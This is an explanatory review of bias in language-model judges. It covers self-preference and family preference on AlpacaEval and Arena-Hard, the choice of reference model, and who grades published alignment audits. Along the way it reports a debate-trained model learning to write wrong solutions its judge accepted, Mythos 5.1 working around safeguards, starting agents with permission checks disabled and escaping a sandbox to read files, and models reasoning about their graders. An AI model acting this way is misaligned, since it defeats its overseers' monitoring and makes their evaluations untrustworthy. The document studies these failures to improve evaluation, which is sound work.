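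The same limit applies to debate as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model earned reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. It soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the solver's fell. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward.

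The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Self-preference may cancel out when both debaters are copies of the judge, but other biases may not if those copies play different roles and learn to write differently.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment has independently varied the judge's family and the debaters' family while keeping the judges equally accurate. The 2024 tournament came closest. It had related and unrelated judges, identical transcripts, swapped sides and an answer key, but its judges differed too much in skill. Carro's experiment had several judges of similar initial accuracy, but its debaters all came from one family.

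The design that *Who Judges Matters* used for ordinary answers would carry over. Take two families, A and B, and have copies of each debate the same questions. Then give every transcript to a judge from each family, chosen so that the two are equally accurate when they answer alone. If acc(j, d) is the accuracy of judge j on debates between copies of d, the effect of being related is

½ × [acc(A, A) − acc(B, A) + acc(B, B) − acc(A, B)]

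Suppose judge A is right on 80% of A's debates and 84% of B's, while judge B is right on 83% of A's and 81% of B's. Both judges average 82%, but the formula gives −3, which means a related judge is three points less accurate than an unrelated one. If the verdicts were independent, 200 debates for each pairing, as in Carro's study, would give a standard error of nearly three points, which is too large to detect such an effect. With 1,000 debates for each pairing, the standard error would be just over one point.

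Debates between A and B, with sides swapped, would measure favouritism separately. Both parts need an answer key. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) had a jury of models decide 60 debates between different models, and the jurors were unanimous in only 38.3% of decisions. The researchers had no answer key or human experts, so they could not check which verdicts were right.

The judges should also answer every question before reading the debate. If a related judge does worse than an unrelated one only because it starts with more of the debaters' mistakes, the two should do equally well on questions they both first got wrong. If the related judge still does worse on those questions, it is harder to correct.

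## Benchmarks that use the judge as the reference model

AlpacaEval 2.0 is the best-known benchmark that uses its judge as the reference model, with GPT-4 Turbo in both roles. Because the reference takes part in every comparison, a judge that favours it affects every contestant's win rate, and no comparison on the leaderboard shows what the rates would otherwise have been. Researchers can detect family preference in a debate by having the debaters swap sides, but a leaderboard with a fixed reference offers no such check.

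### How one model came to fill both roles

In AlpacaEval's first version, GPT-4 compared each contestant's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The best contestants had little room left to improve their scores, as GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons and Claude 88.4%. For version 2.0, the developers made GPT-4 Turbo the reference so that the benchmark would be harder and better reflect the state of the art. They also made it the judge because it cost about half as much as GPT-4. AlpacaEval's documentation lists these changes as two separate improvements.

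The documentation also warns that judges may favour models fine-tuned on their own outputs. As evidence that judges prefer similar models, it cites the very different scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on leaderboards judged by GPT-4 and by Claude. The developers left this uncorrected because training on the judge's outputs did not seem to raise win rates much, so they thought the problem mostly concerned a single model. Their other reason was that the three judges they had tried all ranked a small set of models in the same order.

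The preference leakage experiments cast doubt on the first reason, because GPT-4o gave its own students about five points more on AlpacaEval than an outside judge did. The only evidence from the real leaderboard is a comparison of three Vicuna models' ranks, which is too little to settle the question.

Dubois and colleagues suggest that their correction for answer length could be extended to other biases. They use a regression to predict each verdict from the contestant's strength, the difference in length between its answer and the reference's, and the difficulty of the question. Setting the length difference to zero gives the win rate the contestant would have had if its answers were as long as the reference's. This works because length varies from question to question, so the regression can compare a contestant's short answers with its long ones.

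A term for the judge's self-preference would have the same value in every comparison, because the judge is always the reference model, so the regression could not separate this bias from the reference's quality. Nor could it separate a bias towards models related to the judge from the quality of those models, because a contestant is related to the judge on every question or on none. Estimating either bias requires verdicts from other judges.

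### Arena-Hard's reference and judges

Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, used separate GPT-4 models as reference and judge in the first version of Arena-Hard in 2024. The reference was GPT-4-0314, the original GPT-4 from March 2023, and the judge was GPT-4 Turbo, so the judge compared contestants with an older model from its own family instead of with itself. The judge wrote its own answer to each question before giving a verdict on a five-step scale, and it saw each pair of answers in both orders.

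Arena also tried Claude 3 Opus as the judge. The scores of Claude models generally rose, although Claude still ranked one version of GPT-4 Turbo above itself, and Arena acknowledged a potential self-bias. Part of the rise may have come from Claude's mild verdicts. Claude tended not to call one answer much better than another, which pulls scores towards 50% and so raises the score of any contestant weaker than the reference. Arena used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for the full leaderboard. In its tests, GPT-4 Turbo separated the models more clearly than Claude did and agreed better with human votes.

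*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang et al., 2024) keeps GPT-4-0314 as its example of a strong reference model and names Gemini 1.5 Pro as another possible judge. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* record covers 72 models judged by GPT-4 against GPT-4-0314. Of these, 29 scored above one half, so the reference model was well within the range of the models tested.

Neither benchmark has changed much recently. In May 2026, the *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval* page on Beam, a site that tracks open-source AI tools, listed AlpacaEval's code as stale, with the last change a year earlier. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* collection had received no new data since May 2025. People can still run AlpacaEval in its old form through the evaluation toolkit EvalScope, which as of July 2026 used GPT-4 Turbo as the default judge and GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the default reference. Anyone who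 uses those defaults is comparing a new model with one from November 2023.

### What a lift for the reference does

Let d be a contestant's true advantage over the reference, measured in log-odds as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Let b be the lift the judge gives the reference, and r any lift it gives the contestant. Then

P(judge prefers the contestant) = σ(d + r − b)

Suppose b is 0.3. In an even match, this adds about seven points to the reference's win rate. *Who Judges Matters* reports a similar average family lift, which is larger than most gaps in AlpacaEval's top ten. An unrelated contestant that deserves to win 52% of the time has a d of 0.08 and an r of zero, so its measured win rate is σ(−0.22), or 44.5%. A relative of the judge that deserves 48% and receives the same lift as the reference stays at 48%, so it ranks above the unrelated contestant despite being the weaker model.

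The contestants change places because of r, the lift for the relative. The lift for the reference, b, lowers both contestants equally, so it does not affect their order. Replacing the reference with an equally strong model that the judge does not favour would restore the unrelated contestant's 52%, but it would also raise the relative from 48% to 55.5%. The relative would still be ahead by the same margin in log-odds. Only a different judge, or a correction based on other judges' verdicts, would put the two in the right order.

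The lift for the reference mainly distorts comparisons with the reference itself. AlpacaEval lists its reference, GPT-4 Turbo, at 50%. With a lift of 0.3, a contestant would need a true win rate above 57.4% to appear better, so a developer could wrongly conclude that a new model did not beat GPT-4 Turbo.

The lift for the reference can also change the order of other contestants, because a win rate is an average over questions. Suppose that without the lift, one contestant would beat the reference 52% of the time on every question, while another would win 99% of the time on half the questions and 1% on the other half, or 50% overall. A lift of 0.3 in log-odds lowers the first to 44.5% but the second only to 49.7%, because the second's contests are rarely close. Real contestants differ less than this, so the effect should usually be small.

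### Rankings that depend on the reference

Ranking contestants by their results against one opponent assumes that those results predict how they would do against one another. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on AlpacaEval with 20 models by looking for contradictory verdicts on single questions, such as the judge preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, contradictions appeared on 4% of questions when the three models differed widely in strength and on 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%.

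Over all 805 questions, the win rates contained no such circles, but the margins were not always consistent. GPT-4 Turbo drew with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

GPT-4 Turbo was judging its own answers here, but a constant self-preference cannot explain the mismatch. It would add the same amount to GPT-4 Turbo's strength in both of its matches, so the predicted result would still be correct. Self-preference could explain the extra four points only if it varied with the opponent. A judge that favours itself strongly, but by the same amount against every opponent, can therefore pass a test for contradictions.

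Xu and colleagues attribute the contradictions partly to position bias and partly to judging criteria that seem to shift when answers are similar in quality. Showing GPT-4 Turbo the answers in both orders, instead of in one random order, reduced the contradictions by 17% to 44%. Asking it to reason before giving its verdict made it less sensitive to order, but in the test with three closely matched models, the number of questions that produced contradictions rose from 68 to 153.

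The researchers then used each of the 20 models as the reference in turn. Only four models kept the same place in all 20 rankings, and on average two rankings agreed on 61% of the places.

The proposed remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model plays every other and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the results into a ranking. This modestly raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4% with length control and from 81.4% to 85.4% without it. Of the 190 pairs of models, the length-controlled leaderboard put 17 in a different order from the human ranking, and the round-robin put 13. Length control alone had reduced the number from 35 to 17.

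A round-robin also requires many matches, since a new model must play every other model on the leaderboard. Xu and colleagues propose a shorter tournament that repeatedly matches the new model with the opponent closest to its estimated strength. On a leaderboard of 20, the new model plays five opponents instead of 19, and the rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as those from a round-robin.

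Neither tournament removes favouritism, because the same judge decides every match. Human voters ranked the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo fifth of the 20 models. With this model as judge, the length-controlled AlpacaEval ranking placed it fourth and the round-robin placed it third. The round-robin rated it 50 Elo points above Claude 3 Opus, which implies a 57% win rate against Claude, while human voters rated Claude four points above GPT-4 Turbo. A shift of one or two places is weak evidence of self-preference.

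### Why the strongest model makes a poor reference

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) examined which models work well as references. The researchers used Arena-Hard 2.0, which has 500 difficult user queries and 250 creative writing tasks. Five open-weight judges compared the answers of 22 models in every possible pairing, making 866,250 comparisons in total. For each judge, the researchers could then check how closely the ranking from a single reference matched the ranking from all pairs.

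OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, was the worst reference under all five judges, whether the resulting rankings were compared with the judge's full ranking or with human votes. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using o3 as the reference put 21 of the 231 pairs of models in a different order from the full ranking, compared with five pairs when the reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. The weakest models also made poor references.

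Using o3 as the reference is a problem because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 questions. When two contestants both lose to the reference on a question, that question doesn't show which of them is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a question informative for two contestants if they receive different verdicts against the reference. On average, 45% of questions were informative with o3 as the reference and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share.

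This limits how small a difference the benchmark can detect. Suppose one contestant does better than another on 55% of the informative questions, an edge of five points over an even split. Detecting this with 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level takes 617 informative questions. That means 1,012 questions in total with a reference like o3 Mini and 1,372 with o3, but the benchmark has only 750. A test that also uses the size of each win needs about 930. Detecting an edge of ten points takes only 251 to 341 questions.

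Comparing all pairs of models is, on average, only slightly better than comparing each model with a single reference. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking from all pairs had a correlation of 0.495 with human votes, while the rankings from single references averaged 0.480. The difference was even smaller for the other four judges, and slightly negative for the weakest judge. Comparing all pairs seems useful mainly as protection against a bad choice of reference.

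Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend comparing all pairs when there are at most three models and choosing a middling model as the reference for a larger leaderboard. Organisers can find one with a small test, because ten questions and a few contestants were enough to estimate fairly well how informative each reference would be. A middling reference would usually be a different model from the judge, since organisers want a strong judge, but it could still come from the judge's family.

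The researchers also tested 11 models on AlpacaEval's questions with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. GPT-4 Turbo (Preview), apparently AlpacaEval's own reference, was the second-worst choice of reference. Using it put six of the 55 model pairs in a different order from the full ranking, compared with one pair for each of the two best references. Self-preference cannot explain this result, because DeepSeek-V3 is unrelated to GPT-4 Turbo. Today GPT-4 Turbo would probably be a poor reference for the opposite reason, because many current models are much stronger.

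### When the judge's own answers are the reference

These results show the harm done by a poor reference. To measure the harm done by a judge that grades itself, researchers would have to keep the contestants and reference answers fixed and change only the judge. There is little published evidence of this kind. The closest is a small table from Dubois and colleagues, which keeps GPT-4 Turbo as the reference and compares three models as judges. Each row shows the contestants' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo under one judge.

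| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

The table shows no consistent advantage for GPT-4 Turbo, the reference model, when it judges its own answers. Favouring itself should make the win rates in its row the lowest. They are lower than those in Mistral's row, but Claude gave three of the four contestants even lower rates. The fairest comparison for each match is with a judge that did not take part. Against Claude, GPT-4 Turbo gave itself 7.1 points more than Mistral gave it. Against Mistral, it gave itself 4.5 points less than Claude gave it. For the two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo's figures fall between Claude's and Mistral's.

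All three judges ranked the models in the same order, which the developers found reassuring. But with only five models, most of them far apart, a moderate boost from the judge would seldom change the order. The closest pair under GPT-4 Turbo was Mistral Large and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is from the same family as the judge. Mistral Large led by 2.5 points under GPT-4 Turbo and by 7.7 under Claude. In log-odds, the leads are 0.12 and 0.42, so the June 2023 GPT-4 did 0.3 better under GPT-4 Turbo than under Claude.

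That is the lift assumed in the earlier example, but family preference may not be the cause. Claude also marked this version of GPT-4 down on Arena-Hard, placing it below GPT-3.5 Turbo and several open models. The same comparison shows no lift for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is also related to GPT-4 Turbo.

In one case in Don-Yehiya's experiment, the judge may also have been the reference. The 22 models included Qwen3 235B, and the judges included its Instruct version, although the two may be different releases. The table shows how many of the 231 model pairs changed order, relative to each judge's full ranking, when Qwen3 235B or o3 was the reference.

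| Judge | Qwen3 235B as reference | o3 as reference | Average over all references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 20 | 23 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19 | 21 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 | 21 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 15 | 39 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 | 27 | 15 |

Both references did worst under judges from their own developer (OpenAI makes both o3 and the GPT-OSS models). For o3, a lift from the judge could explain this, because o3 was already dominant and would win even more often, leaving fewer informative questions. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the contestant's chance of winning. If a contestant would win 20% of the time under an unbiased judge, a lift of 0.3 for the reference lowers p to 15.6%, and the benchmark then needs about 21% more questions for the same precision.

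This pattern is only suggestive. For Qwen3 235B, the gap between the Qwen judges and DeepSeek-V3 is one or two pairs. Several other OpenAI models, including o1 and GPT-4.5, worked well as references under GPT-OSS 120B, so sharing a developer with the judge does not by itself make a model a poor reference. The GPT-OSS judges' high ratings of o3 may also have been justified.

The full rankings cannot settle the question, because each comes from the same judge as the ranking it checks. If Qwen overrates its relatives, they rank too high in both. Human votes are a more independent check, and they show no sign of harm. With Qwen3 235B as the judge, the ranking based on its own answers had a correlation of 0.476 with human votes, above that judge's average of 0.415. Rankings based on Qwen3 235B's answers also correlated better than average with human votes under the other four judges.

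Don-Yehiya and colleagues released about 900,000 judgments, which would allow a more direct test that their paper does not report. The test would compare each contestant's win rate against Qwen3 235B under the Qwen judge with its win rate under DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 120B. If Qwen favours its own reference answers, unrelated contestants should all have lower win rates under the Qwen judge. If it also favours its family, win rates should fall less for the four other Qwen models in the experiment. The analysis would also need to account for differences in the judges' skill.

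## Which models grade published alignment evaluations

Outsiders can't rerun a laboratory's pre-release alignment tests with a different judge, as anyone can with AlpacaEval, so they rely on the system card, the document in which the laboratory describes its tests and results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house.

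In-house tests can use different kinds of grader. For example, Anthropic has people run some of its biological and chemical risk tests, but its broadest alignment test relies on models.

### Three models in one audit

Anthropic calls this test the automated behavioural audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the method, describes about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and 2,300 sessions for each model tested. In each session, an investigator model tries to get the tested model to behave badly. The investigator can write the tested model's system prompt, play the user, invent tool results, write parts of the tested model's own turns, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A separate judge model then scores the tested model's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions, including safety and honesty, which makes about 69,000 scores per model.

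A separate judge can still come from the same model family as the target. For example, when Anthropic estimated how much of its research Claude leads, one Claude model gathered the evidence and a separate Claude model judged it.

The investigator can also affect the result, because the judge scores only the behaviour that the investigator brings out. If the investigator and the target share a blind spot, the investigator may never create the situation that would expose it, in which case even an impartial judge would miss it. Anthropic's card includes a section on the audit's potential blind spots.

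Many published conclusions compare Claude models with one another. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the same audit in that model's earlier card. A Claude judge's leniency would cancel out of these comparisons unless the judge is one of the models compared or much closer to one of them than to the others.

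Training data could create such a difference. Mythos 5.1 was trained partly on synthetic data generated by other models. If one of those models later served as judge, it would be grading a model trained partly on its own output, which risks preference leakage.

A grader that is equally lenient toward every model still affects absolute figures. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards, or starting helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If the monitoring caught only one case in ten, the true rate could be close to 0.1%.

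### Does Claude favour transcripts labelled as Claude's?

Anthropic has tested whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it, according to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 showed a bias of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

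For the two strongest models, the effect is about 2% of the scale. The labels in Chae and colleagues' experiment on story elements moved ratings by about 7%. The tasks differed, but Anthropic's result is good evidence that a label alone has little influence on these judges.

However, the test measures only the effect of the label, and a judge can favour familiar text without one. Suppose an impartial judge would give a transcript 5.5. A Claude judge gives it 6.0 because its ratings favour Claude's style, and 6.1 when told that Claude wrote it. The label test would show a bias of 0.1, although the judge's total error is 0.6. The test misses the other 0.5 because it is in both ratings and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

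Measuring the other part would require a crossed design with unlabelled transcripts. The blind experiments on ordinary answers suggest this part may be larger.

Anthropic seems to have continued this line of testing. The Mythos 5.1 card has a section on self-recognition bias. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the next version's November 2026 card, lists a section on self-serving bias. Anthropic's results varied from model to model, so a small effect in one model is only weak evidence about its successors.

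### Checks by people and outsiders

Outside testers also examine Anthropic's models. One partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. It also reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reached findings consistent with Anthropic's own assessment of the risk from automated AI research. These checks can reveal behaviour that the in-house tests missed, but they measure the in-house judge's bias only if the outsiders grade the same transcripts.

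The Mythos 5.1 card also contains Claude's review of the alignment assessment. Such a review may catch factual errors or gaps in the argument, but it is unlikely to catch leniency that the reviewer shares with the judge.

People review very little of what Anthropic's internal agents do. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives figures that Anthropic published that September. An automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of the highest-priority ones. Reading those 50 can reveal false alarms, but people would also have to read unflagged transcripts to find out what the system misses.

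Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the alignment section to clarify, among other things, which evaluations it had built after training the model. Memorised behaviour of the kind Yue and Vance found threatens a test's validity whoever grades it, and a test built after training is less likely to reward such behaviour.

OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Readers should weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and signs that the model can detect when it is being tested. OpenAI's card has a section on "verbalised metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. Anthropic's card has a similar section on grader awareness. A model that reasons about its grader may tailor its answers to it, and this might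 be easier if the grader is a related model with similar standards. The self-preference experiments did not test this, because the judges graded answers that had been written without a particular judge in view.

### Open tools and tests across developers

Petri and Bloom, two open auditing tools, divide the work as Anthropic's audit does: one model probes the target model and a third scores the transcript. The Mythos Preview card includes external comparisons that Anthropic apparently made with Petri. A grader's preference for its own model family matters more in comparisons between developers than in comparisons among Claude models.

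Gray Swan's tracker of December 2026 compares how often agents from different developers cheat. The same concern applies to it to the extent that a language model decides what counts as cheating. If a program can detect the cheating from a record of the agent's actions, the judge's model family does not matter.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. In an exchange like this, the testers did not build the model they are testing. But if each laboratory grades with its own model, the grades can be biased against the model under test rather than in its favor, because the judge is related to that model's rival.

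An exchange could also measure the bias if both laboratories' judges scored the same transcripts, in a crossed design. If the judges scored different transcripts or used different tests, their results could differ for many reasons besides the bias.

### The estimate that Claude leads 26% of research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development AI does. The index used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

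To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned each a level of AI contribution. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved collaboration between people and AI or a higher level of AI contribution, but Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

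Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way to give the public and governments a better view of AI development. The company expects the numbers to shift if laboratories coordinate to slow down. It also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, to monitor measures such as this one. These evaluators would provide a check on the ratings that is independent of Claude.

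The 26% is sensitive to mistakes at the boundary between collaborating on a task and leading it. Let L be the true share of work that Claude leads, and let e be the share of collaborative work that the judge wrongly promotes. With 90% of the work at the collaborative level or above,

measured share = L + e × (0.90 − L)

If the judge wrongly labels one in ten collaborative tasks as led by Claude, a measured share of 26% corresponds to a true share of about 19%. If it instead fails to credit Claude with one in ten of the tasks it led, and makes no mistakes in the other direction, the true share is about 29%.

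The rise since February is harder to explain by leniency alone. If half the work in February was collaborative, a judge that promoted a tenth of that half would have reported at least 5%, but the index was below 1%. The judge must therefore have promoted very little in February, and with the same standards it would probably promote little now. The argument is weaker if the method has changed since February, or if tasks have moved closer to the boundary, where errors are more likely.

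Favouritism towards Claude could push the index up, since the judge decides how much credit to give a related model. It's less clear that this would serve Anthropic's interests. A high figure would make the product look capable, but it would also suggest that the company is closer to AI that can build its own successor, a risk Anthropic still rated as low in its September card. For a safety decision, an underestimate would be more dangerous than an overestimate.

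METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides only indirect evidence about the share of work that AI leads, because it examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Mowshowitz gives METR's estimate of the speedup as roughly 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3.

This cannot confirm the 26%. Suppose the work Claude leads takes no human time, and progress depends only on human time. Research would then be 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. For research to be 1.9 times as fast, the remaining work would have to take 29% less time than before, which is plausible when AI assists with most of it. But a true share of 15% would fit just as well if the remaining work took 38% less time.

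Readers also cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and share its highest-level conclusions. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to read it.

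### Why laboratories use their own models

Confidentiality is the best-documented reason in these records for a developer to grade with its own model. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. The 15,000 tasks came from internal messages and work records, so Anthropic would be unlikely to send them to a competitor's model for grading. Anthropic also has immediate access to its own models, including unreleased ones.

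Capability is another likely reason, since a judge must understand long research records or spot subtle misbehaviour by a very strong model, and few models can. Cost matters too when an audit needs tens of thousands of scores.

These reasons explain the practice, but they are weaker grounds for relying on a related judge alone. Confidentiality does not rule out an outside judge, because a laboratory can run another developer's open-weight model on its own computers, although that model may be less capable. Cost is a weak objection to having people check a sample. By rating 400 tasks chosen at random from the 15,000, they could estimate a share near 26% to within about four percentage points, and comparing their ratings with Claude's would show which way Claude errs. It would be harder to find raters who know the work well enough and have no stake in the answer.

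System cards and similar records can show how often a laboratory's models grade one another, if they name the judge. Measuring the size of the bias also requires a second verdict on the same material. Readers cannot safely use a figure from another task instead. Pombal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was lenient towards its relatives' faulty code but slightly strict towards them on medical conversations. A Claude judge in an alignment audit could therefore be too lenient or too strict towards Claude.

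## Which changes of protocol reduce the bias

An evaluator who suspects that a judge favours its own answers can change what the judge reads, replace the judge, or base the verdict on something other than the judge's opinion. Most tests of disguising the answers or changing the instructions measure self-preference directly, while most tests of using a panel of judges measure accuracy, which is related but different.

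### Disguising the judge's own answer

Hiding authors' names does little to reduce the bias, as the medical rankings showed, because the judge still reads its own text. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested disguising the text as well. It used QuALITY, a set of 2,086 multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3, each picked an option and gave a reason. Each then judged its own answer against the others' in both orders. The researchers kept only verdicts that were the same in both orders, on pairs with exactly one correct answer.

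The researchers were mainly interested in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was correct. They had an outside model, Llama 3.3 70B, replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. All five judges then chose the rival's answer more often, as did four other judges tested later.

| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer was wrong, before | After | Recognition of its own text, before | After |
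|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

A drop in answer quality seems unlikely to explain the swap's effect, since judges that had written neither answer reacted much less to the same change, and 30 annotators who compared 500 answers before and after found no difference in quality. Mahbub and Feng conclude that the swap works by making it harder for the judge to recognise its own text. The table supports this only loosely, since Mistral gained most even though it had hardly ever recognised its own text. Familiarity could also explain the result, because the swap makes the text less predictable too.

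Disguising the style of the answers completely made the bias worse, although a small disguise helps a little. When the researchers had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer in its own style, recognition and self-preference both went up. With both answers in the same style, the judge apparently picked the one whose content it agreed with, which was its own. A judge might also paraphrase an argument badly when it disagrees with it, and the researchers report no separate quality check for the paraphrases.

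A further test put style and belief in conflict by attaching each model's reason to the other's option. The three stronger judges became more willing to choose the rival's correct option when their own reason was attached to it. Both style and belief therefore seem to matter, and disguising the text can remove only the effect of style. Paraphrasing also failed against preference leakage, and the judge's error bias was slightly higher afterwards.

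The synonym swap can reduce accuracy when the judge's own answer is right, because that answer may lose votes it deserves. Over all pairs with one correct answer, six of the nine judges became more accurate and three became less accurate, including DeepSeek-V3, which lost 2.8 percentage points. The swap also changes only the judge's answer, so an evaluator has to treat one contestant's text differently from everyone else's. Mahbub and Feng did not test changing both answers.

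Disguising code gave a similar result. Another model changed the style of programs that two Llama judges had written, and the researchers discarded any rewrite whose output changed. When the judge's own program was wrong, the judge's accuracy rose against eight of twelve opponents and stayed the same against four. Some of these comparisons used only a few dozen programs or fewer.

### Asking for five comparisons instead of one

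Changing the instructions is cheaper. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, first measured self-preference in 20 models on 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. The measure is

self-preference = share of equal pairs in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which it picks a designated answer by another model

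A pick counts only if the judge makes it with the answers in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of equal pairs and the designated answer in 43.4%, so its self-preference was 30.7 points, the highest of any model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −22.9 points. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no significant preference either way.

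The researchers then told four of the models that favoured themselves to judge which answer was better on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before making a final choice. The idea is that one appealing trait, such as familiar formatting, is less likely to sway five separate judgments than a single general one. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but asking the judge to explain its reasoning sometimes increased it.

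Most of that average comes from LongCat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. The average fall for DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma models was only 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the average. The paper describes the final verdict as a majority vote over the five qualities, but the printed instructions have the judge decide on overall quality and allow it to output a single letter, so it may never have made five separate choices.

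The pairs were also only roughly equal in quality. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the margin that defined equal quality, so some of the votes that judges stopped giving their own answers under the new instructions may have been deserved. Yang and colleagues report that the judges could still tell good answers from bad, but tested this only on pairs at least 2.5 points apart.

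More detailed criteria do not reliably reduce self-preference. Ansari and colleagues conclude from their own results and those of Pombal and colleagues that rubric design is not an effective way to control it.

### Why an unrelated judge may still have favourites

Using a judge from another developer removes self-preference by definition, and it removes family preference if the judge's model family really is separate from the contestants', but it does not remove a preference for models similar to the judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models are by how often they agree on multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy would predict.

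For each question, they multiplied the probabilities that two models gave to each option and added up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. It is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew at random from its own probabilities. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p and q, and each question has m options, independent models would agree at a rate of

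expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / (m − 1)

and the similarity score is

similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two models each give the correct option a probability of 0.7 on average, and each question has four options. Their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 / 3 = 0.52. If their actual agreement is 0.64, their similarity is 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25. The similarity would be 0 if they agreed at the expected rate and 1 if they gave identical answers with complete certainty.

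Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges tended to accept more answers from models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

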